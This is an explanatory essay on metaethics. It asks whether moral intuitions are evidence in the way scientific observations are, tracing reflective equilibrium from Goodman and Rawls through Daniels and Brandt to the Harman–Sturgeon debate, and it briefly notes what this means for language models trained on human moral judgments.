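# Moral intuitions as observations: the naturalist comparison of ethics with science, and what it implies for AI

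## What it means to treat a moral intuition as an observation

Moral philosophers commonly test a general principle by comparing what it implies about a particular case with their intuition about that case. Scientists seem to do much the same when they compare a theory's prediction with an instrument reading. Whether these are the same activity is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and how anyone could know that one is true. Some philosophers hold that ethics and science share a method of adjusting theory and evidence to each other, and that ethics is no worse off for starting from judgments that earlier beliefs have already shaped. Others reply that an instrument reading depends on the thing it measures, while a moral intuition may depend only on the person's upbringing.

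The dispute matters for AI because a language model learns to predict text written mostly by people, and it gets its moral judgments from that text. If human intuitions are evidence about right and wrong, a model that agrees with them might add to that evidence or might only repeat it. Which it does depends on what makes an intuition evidence.

### The terms of the dispute

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true, and true largely independently of what anyone thinks about them. For a realist, cruelty would still be wrong in a society where everybody approved of it. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, describes the core of the view as two commitments: people who make moral judgments purport to report facts, and there are such facts, so some of the reports are true. Error theorists accept the first commitment but deny that there are any moral facts. Non-cognitivists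 reject the first, because they think a person who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude, not reporting a fact. Boyd (1988), in *How to be a Moral Realist*, adds a claim that someone who accepts moral facts could still doubt, which is that ordinary moral reasoning, together with ordinary factual reasoning, is in many circumstances a reliable way to improve moral knowledge.

Naturalism in ethics is the view that moral properties are natural properties, which can be studied empirically like those of psychology or biology. In one of Sayre-McCord's examples, if being valuable were the same property as being pleasant, psychologists could find out what is valuable by finding out what is pleasant. Realists need not be naturalists. G. E. Moore, a realist, argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is a simple property outside the natural order, because one can always grant that something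 is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Naturalists answer that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was.

Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, who all studied or worked at Cornell University, were both realists and naturalists. Brogaard and Slote (2022) discuss them in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* under their usual label, "Cornell realists". Naturalism helps the comparison with science because natural properties have effects. If wrongness is a natural property, it could be one cause of somebody's belief that an act is wrong, much as a fever is one cause of a thermometer reading.

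A moral intuition is a moral judgment, about a case or a principle, that a person does not consciously infer from other beliefs. For example, someone might hear of a doctor killing a healthy patient for his organs and immediately think it wrong. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that a person makes with confidence and in conditions that favor judging well. John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the term standard, had in mind conditions such as knowing the relevant facts, being calm, and having nothing to gain or lose by the answer. A juror whose brother is on trial may have strong intuitions about the right verdict but no considered judgment about it.

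Critics often use "intuition" and "considered judgment" interchangeably, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that a person may reach a considered judgment by inference. The difference affects the comparison with science, because an intuition resembles an observation in being immediate, while a considered judgment resembles a careful observation, made after checking the lighting and the state of the instrument.

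Harman (1977), in *Ethics and Observation*, defines an observation as an immediate judgment that a person makes in response to a situation without conscious reasoning. A nurse who glances at a thermometer and thinks "he has a fever" has made an observation, and so has a passer-by who sees a man kick a dog and thinks "that's wrong". Harman accepts that moral observation, in this sense, exists. Many of philosophers' moral intuitions fall outside the definition because they are about imagined cases, which nobody perceives. Harman likens those intuitions to a physicist's thought experiments, in which the physicist compares a hypothesis with a sense of what should happen that comes from long familiarity with current theory.

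Foundationalism and coherentism are views about what justifies a belief. People usually justify one belief by citing another, which needs justifying in turn, and nobody can continue the chain forever. Foundationalism is the view that the chain ends in beliefs that need no support from others. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who wrote in the 1930s, thought one such belief was that we have a duty to keep our promises unless a stronger duty overrides it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, he held that merely understanding this claim can justify a person in believing it. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, with no privileged starting beliefs. For a coherentist, the conviction that slavery is unjust gets its support from beliefs about suffering, freedom and equality, and those beliefs get some of their support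 from it. Observation looks like the foundation of science, so anyone who gives intuitions the same role in ethics seems to need them as foundations too.

### Testing "save the greater number"

The dominant method in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, named for the state a person reaches by adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they fit. Rawls introduced the method into ethics and Norman Daniels developed it. A pair of hospital cases from Harman shows how it works.

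Take the principle that if our choice determines whether one person or five people die, we should always save the five. Six accident victims arrive in an emergency room. One is so badly hurt that saving that person would use all the doctor's resources and leave the other five to die. The principle implies that the doctor should treat the five. That seems right, so the case supports the principle. In another hospital, five patients are dying, and each needs a different organ. A healthy man with the right tissue type is there for routine tests, and the doctor could kill him and distribute his organs. The principle implies that the doctor should do so, since one person would die instead of five, but almost nobody can accept this. Harman concludes that the case disconfirms the principle.

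An obvious repair is to say that one should save the greater number unless doing so means killing somebody who would otherwise live. The new principle fits both hospital cases, but it conflicts with a common judgment about the trolley case. There, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it. One could narrow the exception, perhaps to killing a person as a means of saving others, or keep it and decide that turning the trolley is wrong. A convinced utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall results, may instead keep the original principle and give up the judgment about Room 306, or may argue that patients would soon avoid a hospital that killed them. The method permits all of these moves. Harman likewise says that when theory and observation conflict,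 scientists sometimes revise the theory and sometimes decide that the observer made a mistake.

A person who stops once the principles fit the initial judgments, with only minor corrections, has reached a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, the person must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. In the hospital cases, the person would ask, among other things, whether the difference between killing a person and letting one die matters enough to support the exception.

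Most philosophers read the procedure as coherentist, since every part of it is open to revision. But it is arguably a modest foundationalism, because principles and theories change the equilibrium only if the person deliberating comes to judge that they are right. The exception about killing, for example, was added because it matched what people already thought about Room 306.

### What a radiologist sees

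A critic could object that upbringing shapes the judgment about Room 306, and that people raised differently might not share it. Perhaps the test compares one moral theory with another that people absorbed as children. The realist's reply begins with the fact that scientific observation is theory-laden too, meaning that its content or interpretation depends on theories the observer already holds.

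A chest X-ray is an ordinary example. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) showed X-rays for a fifth of a second to 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 of them, and to 18 final-year medical students, and asked them whether anything was abnormal. The radiologists did far better than chance, while the students were guessing. When the X-rays were upside down, the radiologists did worse, though still better than chance. An inverted X-ray contains the same marks as an upright one, so part of their skill must lie in knowing how the parts of a normal chest image fit together.

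A further experiment supports the same conclusion. When a marker showed people in advance where to look, and they only had to decide whether that spot held a nodule, the students beat chance too. The radiologists' lead over them shrank from about 1 to about 0.6 on a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing. Some of that may be because nodules are easy to recognize.

The classic source for the idea is Norwood Russell Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). In Hanson's example, a physicist looks at an X-ray tube and sees an X-ray tube, while a child sees a complicated lamp bulb. Hanson argued that the physicist does not see the same thing as the child and then add an interpretation, just as a practiced reader does not first see marks on a page and then work out that they are words. He granted that the physicist and the child look at the same object, but thought that this explained very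 little about research. On Rosenhagen's (2019) reading, Hanson held that theory-ladenness is essential to scientific observation, because an observation with no theory in it could have no bearing on what scientists know.

Thomas Kuhn took the idea further in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported an ordinary red one and noticed something was wrong only after repeated showings. Kuhn inferred that scientists who hold rival theories may see different things when they watch the same experiment.

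The playing cards show how expectation can hide what is in front of an observer, but theory-ladenness is often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer. Its reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain theoretical claims about thermometers are true, whether or not the nurse has ever thought about them, and people still reasonably rely on thermometers. Theory-ladenness becomes a problem when the assumptions guarantee the result. Robert Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment to measure the charge of the electron on the assumption that charge comes in equal units, but the drops could still have behaved in a way that showed the assumption to be false.

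Moral realists can say the same of intuitions. Harman, who went on to argue against the parallel with science, agrees that a person needs a moral outlook to see an act as unjust, just as they need a good deal of background knowledge to see a child as a child. In this respect, he accepts, moral beliefs are no different from any others. His point removes one reason to distrust intuitions, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

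### Three claims that people run together

Someone who compares ethics with science may mean that the two share a method, that intuitions play the role in ethics that observations play in science, or that intuitions are reliable, meaning that people tend to have them when they are true and not when they are false. Philosophers have accepted some of these claims and rejected others, and each needs its own support.

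The claim about method is the easiest to defend, because it describes what inquirers do and the hospital cases are a fair sample of that, but it also establishes the least. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, astrologers and medical quacks also cite observations in support of their theories. They differ from scientists in what sort of data they use, where the data come from and what they do with them. Astrologers could spend centuries adjusting their principles and their readings of particular horoscopes to fit each other without learning anything about the planets.

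Boyd accepts that ethics and science share a method, but holds that observation plays the same role in both and that moral intuitions are more like a trained physicist's hunches. Boyd's essay treats the suggestion that intuitions take the place of observations in ethics as a challenge that realists have to meet. Harman's position is almost the reverse. Harman allows that people use immediate moral judgments to test principles, as they use perceptual judgments to test beliefs about the world, but argues that these moral judgments still seem not to be evidence of moral facts, because a person's psychology is enough to explain them. An intuition can therefore be used like an observation in an argument but lack the sensitivity to the thing under study that makes observations valuable.

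One can also trust intuitions without putting much weight on the comparison with science. In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer holds that nobody can know moral truths by observation, but that intuition still justifies moral beliefs because it is reasonable, other things being equal, to assume that things are the way they appear. This principle concerns when to believe an appearance. How often appearances are right is a separate question, which takes research to answer even in radiology.

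Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, asked radiologists for a first impression of mammograms, some from women who had cancer and some from women who developed it two or three years later. The radiologists did slightly better than chance, and letting them look for as long as they liked before giving that impression made no consistent difference. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* covers 39 radiologists who gave half-second impressions of mammograms on two occasions. Only 13 of them were consistent enough with themselves to meet the minimum standard for reliability, and they agreed poorly with one another. Radiologists do much better when they can search an image properly. Raat and colleagues could measure the accuracy of first impressions because they knew which women had cancer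 or later developed it. Nobody has a comparable set of answers for scoring the judgment about Room 306.

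## 1951 to 1979: intuitions become the data of moral theory

Logicians also have no list of valid inferences against which to check a proposed rule of logic, yet people trust some rules and reject others. In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman explained how people decide which rules to trust, and moral philosophers took his explanation as a model for their own subject.

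### Goodman's virtuous circle

Goodman was writing about induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had pointed out in the eighteenth century that a prediction neither reports past experience nor follows logically from it. He thought people predict as they do because repeated experience forms a habit. Critics usually complained that this explained why people make predictions but not what justifies them.

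Goodman approached the problem through deduction. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and in Goodman's view the rules are justified by their agreement with the particular deductions that people make and accept. Suppose somebody proposes the rule that if all As are Bs, then all Bs are As. It would let us infer "all mammals are dogs" from "all dogs are mammals", which nobody will accept, so we drop the rule. We also reject inferences that conflict with rules we accept. A gambler who has just seen ten reds in a row may feel sure that black is due, but if he accepts, on reflection, that one spin of the wheel has no effect on the next, he has to give up the inference.

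This looks circular, as Goodman admitted, because the rules and the inferences justify each other. He called the circle "virtuous" because they can also correct each other, and he thought their agreement was all the justification either needed. He compared this process of adjustment to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to cover the things people ordinarily call trees, and it can then settle cases that ordinary usage leaves open. Sometimes a definition overrules usage, as when we accept a definition of "fish" that leaves out whales.

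Some critics think Goodman gave too much weight to actual practice, since psychologists have found that errors in reasoning are widespread. His defenders can answer that he meant practice after correction. His claim was also more modest than it first appears, because he denied that anybody knows which predictions will come true and thought that justifying induction was the same task as defining valid induction. A moral philosopher who borrows this account gets a way to justify principles, but no guarantee that they are true.

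### Rawls's competent judges

Rawls had published a similar idea four years before Goodman's book. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he compared ethics to the study of inductive logic, which looks for criteria that match how people already weigh evidence. He wanted principles for settling conflicts of interest and proposed to find them in the judgments of competent people.

For Rawls, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the relevant facts, reasons with an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as if they were the judge's own. He deliberately left the judge's moral principles out of the definition. If he had defined competent judges as people who apply certain principles, their verdicts could not have supported those principles.

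A judgment must then pass seven tests to count as considered. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and have nothing to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind. The judge must have looked into the facts, heard all sides, and feel certain of the verdict. Other competent judges must have decided similar cases in the same way. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles, because verdicts derived from a principle are not a fair test of it.

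Some of these tests are very strict. Requiring a real case would exclude the judgment about Room 306, along with most of the thought experiments that moral philosophers now use. But the ban on applying principles is too weak for its purpose, because it rules out only conscious use. Somebody who absorbed a principle in childhood and applies it without noticing will pass.

Rawls then looked for what he called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. He thought there was more reason to accept the principles if competent judges came to agree with them after open discussion, and if they settled cases that had puzzled people, much as a good scientific theory predicts facts that nobody knew. He thought the principles should also sometimes override a judgment. For example, people often blame somebody for a trait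 he could not have avoided, then withdraw the blame when they remember that this is unfair.

Rawls wrote that his method did not depend on whether considered judgments came from insight into special moral properties or from emotions with psychological and social causes. His critics would later insist on this question. He held that moral knowledge was objective if there was a reasonable procedure for deciding between moral claims.

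### Evidence about justice, or about us

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" and used a simpler test for which moral judgments to count. They had to be made calmly, impartially and without hesitation. He dropped his 1951 requirement of wide agreement and wrote that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the reader and the author counted.

Philosophers still argue over how much a filter should remove. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight proposes admitting hesitant judgments and rejecting them later if necessary. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right convictions who feels a faint, uncertain attraction to equality. Rawls's filter would remove the judgments that might correct the person's other ones. Fanselow, following Michael DePaul, would have people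 exclude only the judgments they themselves think are likely to be wrong, since any general list of error-prone conditions is already a disputed theory about moral knowledge. None of these filters would remove the judgment that some castes are impure if it were held by a calm, well-informed and confident person who grew up believing it.

Rawls used the surviving judgments to check a thought experiment he called the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents, wealth or position in it. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would permit inequalities only where these made the worst-off as well off as possible. But if the chosen principles had conflicted with a firm conviction, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, he would have had to change either his description of the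 original position or the conviction. In a footnote to this passage, he refers readers to Goodman.

Used in this way, convictions seem to be evidence about justice, but elsewhere in the book Rawls treats them as evidence about people. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (Mikhail 2011) collects passages in which Rawls describes a theory of justice as a description of our sense of justice, and compares the work with linguistics. Linguists work out a grammar partly by asking native speakers which sentences sound right. The answers are good evidence because the linguist is studying an ability the speakers have. In the same way, intuitions are data about a person's moral sense, whether or not they are reliable about anything else.

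Mikhail thinks Rawls's two aims are compatible, since Goodman had already argued against drawing a sharp line between describing a practice and justifying it. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Daniels finds a more important difference between a sense of justice and a grammar. People ask whether someone ought to have their sense of justice, especially when others disagree with it, but nobody asks whether a person ought to have their grammar once a linguist has found the rules behind their speech.

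Rawls expanded on the method in *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1974), where he wrote that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from verdicts on particular cases to abstract conditions that any moral view should meet. Each judgment has some initial credibility, meaning the support it has before anyone considers how it fits with other beliefs. A general conviction can therefore count against a verdict on a case, and vice versa. Rawls also described the inquiry as "a kind of psychology" that did not presuppose objective moral truths, so realists who want the method to find such truths need it to do more than he claimed.

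### Daniels adds a third set of beliefs

Narrow equilibrium can change people's minds. Daniels gives the example of rationing medical care by age, which many people at first think is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that people age but don't change race, so a policy that treats the old and the young differently, applied over whole lifetimes, need not treat any person worse than another. Some conclude, to their own surprise, that age rationing could be acceptable.

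However, a utilitarian and a libertarian can each reach a narrow equilibrium, and the method gives neither of them a reason to change their view. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, Daniels (1996) attributes this problem to the assumption that a moral theory consists only of judgments and principles. On that assumption, philosophers have to treat the judgments as specially trustworthy, treat the principles as self-evident, or settle for consistency between the two. Consistency is a weak test if the judgments only reflect somebody's class, culture or self-interest.

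Daniels therefore added background theories to the judgments and principles, to supply reasons for preferring some principles to others. Rawls's background theories include views of what persons are and what morality is for, an account of fair procedures and a general theory of society. They explain why the original position is a fair way to choose principles. According to Mikhail, this is a larger change than Daniels suggested. For Rawls, a wide equilibrium still described a person's sense of justice, after that person had considered the rival views. Daniels dropped the idea that the method was a way to study human psychology.

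Daniels required the background theories to support the principles on grounds to some degree independent of the considered judgments that the principles already match, because otherwise the theories would add no support of their own. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example that fails this requirement. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle that says so. She then defends the principle with two background theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. Together the theories support the principle, but if she denies responsibility only because of her original conviction, she is counting that conviction twice.

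Daniels compared this with the difference between a scientific law and an accidental generalization. Every coin in somebody's pocket may be more than ten years old, but no theory explains why, and nobody would expect the same of the next coin. "Copper conducts electricity" fits a theory of metals that is supported by other evidence. A moral principle that merely summarizes our verdicts could be like the generalization about the coins. DePaul objects that a large enough range of cases might expose an accidental generalization without any background theory. That would work if the verdicts are sound, but if a prejudice affects all of them, more cases will only make the principle look better supported.

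The background theories are also only partly independent, because they are partly moral and so rest on moral judgments too. Weissbord, in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, asks why anyone should rely on those judgments. If the answer is that they lead to principles we find acceptable, the justification is coherence again. Daniels could say that everything is open to revision, including the judgment that it is wrong to inflict pain for no reason, although he thought we might have to imagine people very unlike ourselves before we gave that one up. Openness to revision is a virtue in a set of beliefs, but it does not connect them to the facts. This worry later became known as the isolation objection.

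### Hare, Singer and Brandt

Daniels was answering three utilitarian critics. In 1973, R. M. Hare accused Rawls of making the truth of a moral theory depend on agreement with people's opinions. He argued that people's moral judgments can test an anthropological theory about what people think they ought to do, but not a principle about what they ought to do. In 1974, Peter Singer made the related objection that, under Rawls's method, two people from societies with different considered judgments may each arrive at a theory that is valid for them, and neither will be wrong. Singer also asked why we should not assume that our judgments come from discarded religions, odd views about sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive.

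O'Neil defends Rawls in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replying that the method relies on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such. On this view, ethics, like science, needs only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and every such procedure must eventually appeal to some moral consensus. This defense fits the Rawls of 1951 better than the Rawls of 1971, who had stopped asking for wide agreement. It also leaves Singer's question open, since people may agree merely because they had similar upbringings.

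Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) contains the most damaging version of the complaint. Brandt described how a person might carry out the adjustment. As Fanselow explains it, the person gives each belief a number for how strongly they hold it and, when beliefs conflict, keeps the consistent set with the highest total.

To put invented numbers on the two hospital cases, suppose someone gives 0.9 to the judgment that the emergency-room doctor should treat the five, 0.95 to the judgment that killing the healthy man is wrong, and 0.7 to the principle that we should always save the greater number. The principle conflicts with the judgment about the healthy man. Keeping that judgment gives a total of 1.85 and keeping the principle gives 1.6, so she drops the principle. Another person, whose upbringing left her with only 0.4 for the judgment about the healthy man, would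 follow the same procedure just as correctly and keep the principle, because 1.6 is more than 1.3.

The numbers measure how firmly people believe things. Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that firmer moral beliefs are more credible. If they aren't, the method may amount to a "reshuffling of moral prejudices", and making false beliefs coherent doesn't make them true. Fanselow adds the case of a dogmatist who would give up every other belief before one favorite conviction. That conviction will survive in any equilibrium she reaches, however strong the evidence against it.

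Observation reports seem to be in a better position. When a nurse sees a cup on a table, light from the cup reaches her eyes, her eyes send signals to her brain, and she comes to believe the cup is there. In ordinary conditions she would not have believed this if there had been no cup, so we have a reason to give her report some weight before we check whether it fits with anything else. Nobody had given a similar account of the judgment that killing the healthy man is wrong. Some eighteenth-century philosophers had thought people had a special faculty for perceiving moral facts, but modern defenders of reflective equilibrium did not believe in one.

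### Daniels's reply

Daniels answered that people relied on observations before they could explain why observations are generally reliable and when they go wrong. They could explain this only after they had built up a good deal of theory. Moral theory might one day explain the reliability of considered judgments in a similar way, so Daniels thought it premature to demand that explanation before using the judgments at all.

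He was right about the order of events. People trusted their eyes long before anybody understood light or the retina, and they were right to. If they had waited for a theory of vision, they could not have made the observations that the theory rests on. So the lack of a causal explanation does not by itself disqualify a kind of judgment.

In the meantime, though, people had other reasons to trust their eyes. Someone who saw a cup could reach out and touch it, and someone who saw a ditch and ignored it would fall in. These successes and failures gave eyesight a track record that did not depend on any theory of vision. Daniels's comparison leaves out this record, which is part of the reason to trust observation. Considered judgments would need a comparable record to deserve the same trust while the theory is still missing. Whether they could have one is the problem of calibration, which means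 checking an instrument against cases whose answers are known in some other way.

Fanselow points out another gap. An explanation of our judgments might show that they are unreliable, as has happened outside ethics with dowsing. Dowsers feel a rod dip when they walk over what they take to be underground water, but the rod dips because they move their hands slightly without realizing it, and the water plays no part. Singer had already suggested explanations that would discredit moral judgments in the same way, while Daniels had only said that a favorable explanation was possible. Fanselow concludes that the reply is at best inconclusive.

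Defenders of the method also reply that nobody has a causal story for logic or mathematics, yet people trust their judgments there. This is good reason to doubt that every credible belief needs a causal story. But Goodman's account of logic required only that rules agree with accepted inferences. A philosopher who wants only that kind of agreement in ethics has little reason to worry about Brandt's objection. A realist wants people's judgments to be evidence of something that does not depend on them, and Goodman offered no argument for that.

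Daniels also turned the objection on Brandt, who wanted to replace intuitions with desires. Brandt would have us base moral principles on the desires that survive as much criticism from facts and logic as possible, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". As Daniels says in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, society shaped our desires as well as our moral judgments, and facts and logic alone cannot remove its influence. This is a fair criticism of Brandt's alternative, but it doesn't make intuitions more credible, since both methods may lack a foundation.

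In *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*, DePaul defends the method more cautiously. He grants that it isn't guaranteed to lead to the truth, but argues that it is the only method that leads to rational moral beliefs. He may be right, since people who reason as well as they can from the evidence they have are rational even if that evidence is poor. But this doesn't answer Brandt, who asked how good the evidence is.

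The reply therefore justifies continuing moral inquiry, but not yet trusting the intuitions it relies on. It also gets weaker the longer the explanation takes. Daniels's encyclopedia entry, first published in 2003, still lists the answer that it is premature to ask for a causal story. By then some realists, including Boyd, had tried to supply one. To help a realist, the story would have to show that the wrongness of cruelty helps cause people to believe that cruelty is wrong, and Harman had argued in 1977 that we can explain the belief without appealing to that wrongness.

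## 1977 to 1988: Harman's burning cat and Sturgeon's reply

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman imagines that you come round a corner and see some young people pour gasoline over a cat and set it on fire. He grants that you can see this is wrong without having to work it out. He then asks whether you react this way because the act really is wrong, or only because your upbringing gave you a certain moral sensibility.

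Harman could not distinguish ethics from science just by pointing to the influence of upbringing, because he had granted that all observation is theory-laden. So he looked for the difference in how we explain why people observe what they do.

### The proton and the cat

A cloud chamber is a container of vapor in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail. A physicist testing a theory looks into one, sees a trail and thinks, without conscious reasoning, "There goes a proton."

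The physicist's training is part of the explanation for this thought, since somebody who had never heard of protons would see only a streak. But the best explanation also includes a proton, which went through the chamber and caused the trail that the physicist saw and had been trained to recognize. Because we need the proton to explain the thought, the thought is evidence that a proton was there, and so for the theory that predicted it. Harman adds that if the physicist's state of mind could explain the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. This would be true of a physicist so eager for a result that he took every smudge for a proton's trail.

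To explain why you thought "that's wrong" about the cat, we have to assume that the children were burning it and that you have moral views that condemn such things. We don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat was wrong. Your thought is therefore evidence about the fire and you, but apparently not about right and wrong. Harman says the same of the judgment that the doctor must not kill the healthy man in Room 306.

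One could object that moral principles do explain moral observations. You observe that burning the cat was wrong, and the principle that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering explains why it was. Harman answers that "observation" is ambiguous. It can mean what you observe, that the children are acting wrongly, or your observing it, an event in your mind at a particular time. The principle may explain why the act was wrong, but it does not seem to explain why the thought occurred to you. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. Ethics seems to have no such chain, because the wrongness of the act does not seem to cause anything you see.

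This is how Harman can say that the hospital cases test a moral principle but do not test it against the world. A principle can fit or conflict with what people observe, meaning what they judge to be so. But the fact that they make these judgments supports the principle only if the principle's truth helps explain why they make them.

If someone suggests that the children burned the cat precisely because doing so was wrong, Harman replies that their belief that it was wrong would explain the act, whether or not the belief was true.

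Numbers have no effect on our senses either, but Harman thinks observation supports mathematics indirectly, because scientists need it to explain what they observe. Nobody seems to need moral principles for this purpose. Clarke-Doane, in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, argues that philosophers have misunderstood this contrast by confusing the challenge of justifying our beliefs about a subject with that of explaining why those beliefs are reliable. The usefulness of arithmetic in physics, for example, might justify our believing it without explaining how people get arithmetic right when numbers have no effect on them.

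### Average Americans and yellow objects

Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain anything we observe about a particular American, yet we accept them because we can define them in terms of facts about individual Americans. Moral facts might likewise be reducible to natural facts, perhaps facts about people's interests and the roles they play, and these could help explain what we observe. Cline points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (2015) that Harman later defended such a reduction, along with a form of moral relativism.

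But nobody can state the reduction precisely. We can't state one for colors either, but Harman thought we still have reason to believe in colors because we keep mentioning them in our explanations. We say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, and replacing this with a description of surfaces and wavelengths would be very cumbersome. By contrast, he thought there was never any point, even in practice, in explaining someone's moral judgment by what is actually right or wrong.

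The argument needs a principle connecting explanation with justification. It would rule out too much to say that people know a fact only if the fact helps to explain their belief in it. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, objects that someone who sees a pot of water on the stove can know that it will boil, although the future boiling does not explain the belief. He suggests instead that we may start out justified in believing in facts of a certain kind, but lose this justification if we have good reason to think that they play no part in the best explanation of our evidence, unless the evidence itself already includes such facts.

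An intuitionist could object to that last condition. If you can see that burning the cat is wrong, perhaps the wrongness itself is part of your evidence and doesn't have to explain anything. Harman counts only the fact that you had the thought as evidence. He applies the same standard to the physicist, but someone who trusts intuition could reject it in both cases.

### What if it hadn't been wrong?

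Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the Cornell realists, replied in 1985 that we explain things by moral facts all the time. For example, we say that Hitler started a world war and ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon also discusses Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Woodworth looked after his own comfort instead of organizing a proper search, and Sturgeon explains this by saying that Woodworth was "no damned good."

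The slavery example is more ambitious because it explains a historical puzzle. Slavery was very old, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Part of the explanation, as quoted in Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America. If this is right, the badness of slavery helps explain what people did and came to believe.

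Sturgeon also proposed a test for whether an assumption is irrelevant to an explanation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets it out in detail. If the assumption is completely irrelevant, what we are explaining would have happened even if the assumption had been false, and we could have explained it just as well. So to find out whether the wrongness of burning the cat is irrelevant to explaining your judgment, we should ask whether you would have made the same judgment if the children had been doing nothing wrong.

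If we keep our ordinary moral beliefs when we answer this, the moral fact passes the test in all three cases. Philosophers generally agree that moral facts supervene on natural facts, meaning that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat, and you would have seen that and not thought it wrong. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the traits that led him to give his orders. If slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

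These answers depend on the observer. Someone who hates children, and assumes that any child having fun must be up to no good, would also have condemned the children for petting the cat, so the wrongness of burning it doesn't help explain that person's judgment. A realist can therefore use Sturgeon's test to distinguish observers whose judgments respond to moral facts from those whose judgments don't, at least if we already have a rough idea of what the moral facts are.

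Harman might instead have been asking whether you would still have thought the act wrong if it had not been wrong but everything else about the scene, including the fire and the cat's pain, had been the same. Surely you would have, and Sturgeon agrees, but he points out that this means imagining that our basic moral beliefs are wildly mistaken. Protons fail this version of the test too. If the physicist's theory were wildly mistaken, and trails of this kind had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have seen the trail and thought "There goes a proton."

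Sturgeon argues, as Cline describes it, that the contrast appears only if we assume that the physicist's theory is roughly true while the moral views of the person watching the cat are roughly false. Protons and moral facts both pass Harman's test if we hold both sets of background beliefs fixed, and either fails if we allow the beliefs about it to be wildly wrong. Harman would need another reason to treat the two differently.

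Theory-ladenness can't supply that reason, because both sides accept that observations are theory-laden. But it can't vindicate moral observation either. A person brought up to find cat-burning funny would have a theory-laden reaction to the fire, just as you would, and at least one of you would be wrong. Sturgeon's comparison shows that you and the physicist both depend on background beliefs being roughly true, but it gives us no reason to think that our moral beliefs are. Sturgeon was entitled to assume this for the sake of argument, since he was answering an argument against moral facts, not trying to prove that they exist.

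### Harman asks for a mechanism

Harman replied in 1986 that the test was too easy to pass. A philosopher might hold that moral properties are epiphenomenal, meaning that they always accompany certain natural properties but have no effects of their own. That philosopher could still agree that you would not have condemned the children if they had not been acting wrongly, because they would then have been doing something else. Harman wanted an account of how an act's wrongness could help cause someone to disapprove of it.

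A whistling kettle illustrates the problem. It may be true that if the kettle had not been whistling, the water would not have been hot enough to scald the cook, even though the whistle does not scald anybody. We can check this by removing the whistle and boiling the water again. But we can't remove the wrongness from burning a cat and leave the cruelty as it was, because moral facts supervene on natural ones. Sturgeon's answer about the cat would therefore be the same whether or not the wrongness had any influence. His test can refute the claim that moral facts make no difference in his sense, but it can't show that they influence anything.

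In 1988 Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, a moral realist, distinguished facts that are relevant to an explanation from facts that the explanation needs. Schechter explains that examples in which we readily cite moral facts are not enough to answer Harman. If natural facts alone could explain the same things equally well, that explanation would be simpler, so the best explanation would not include moral facts.

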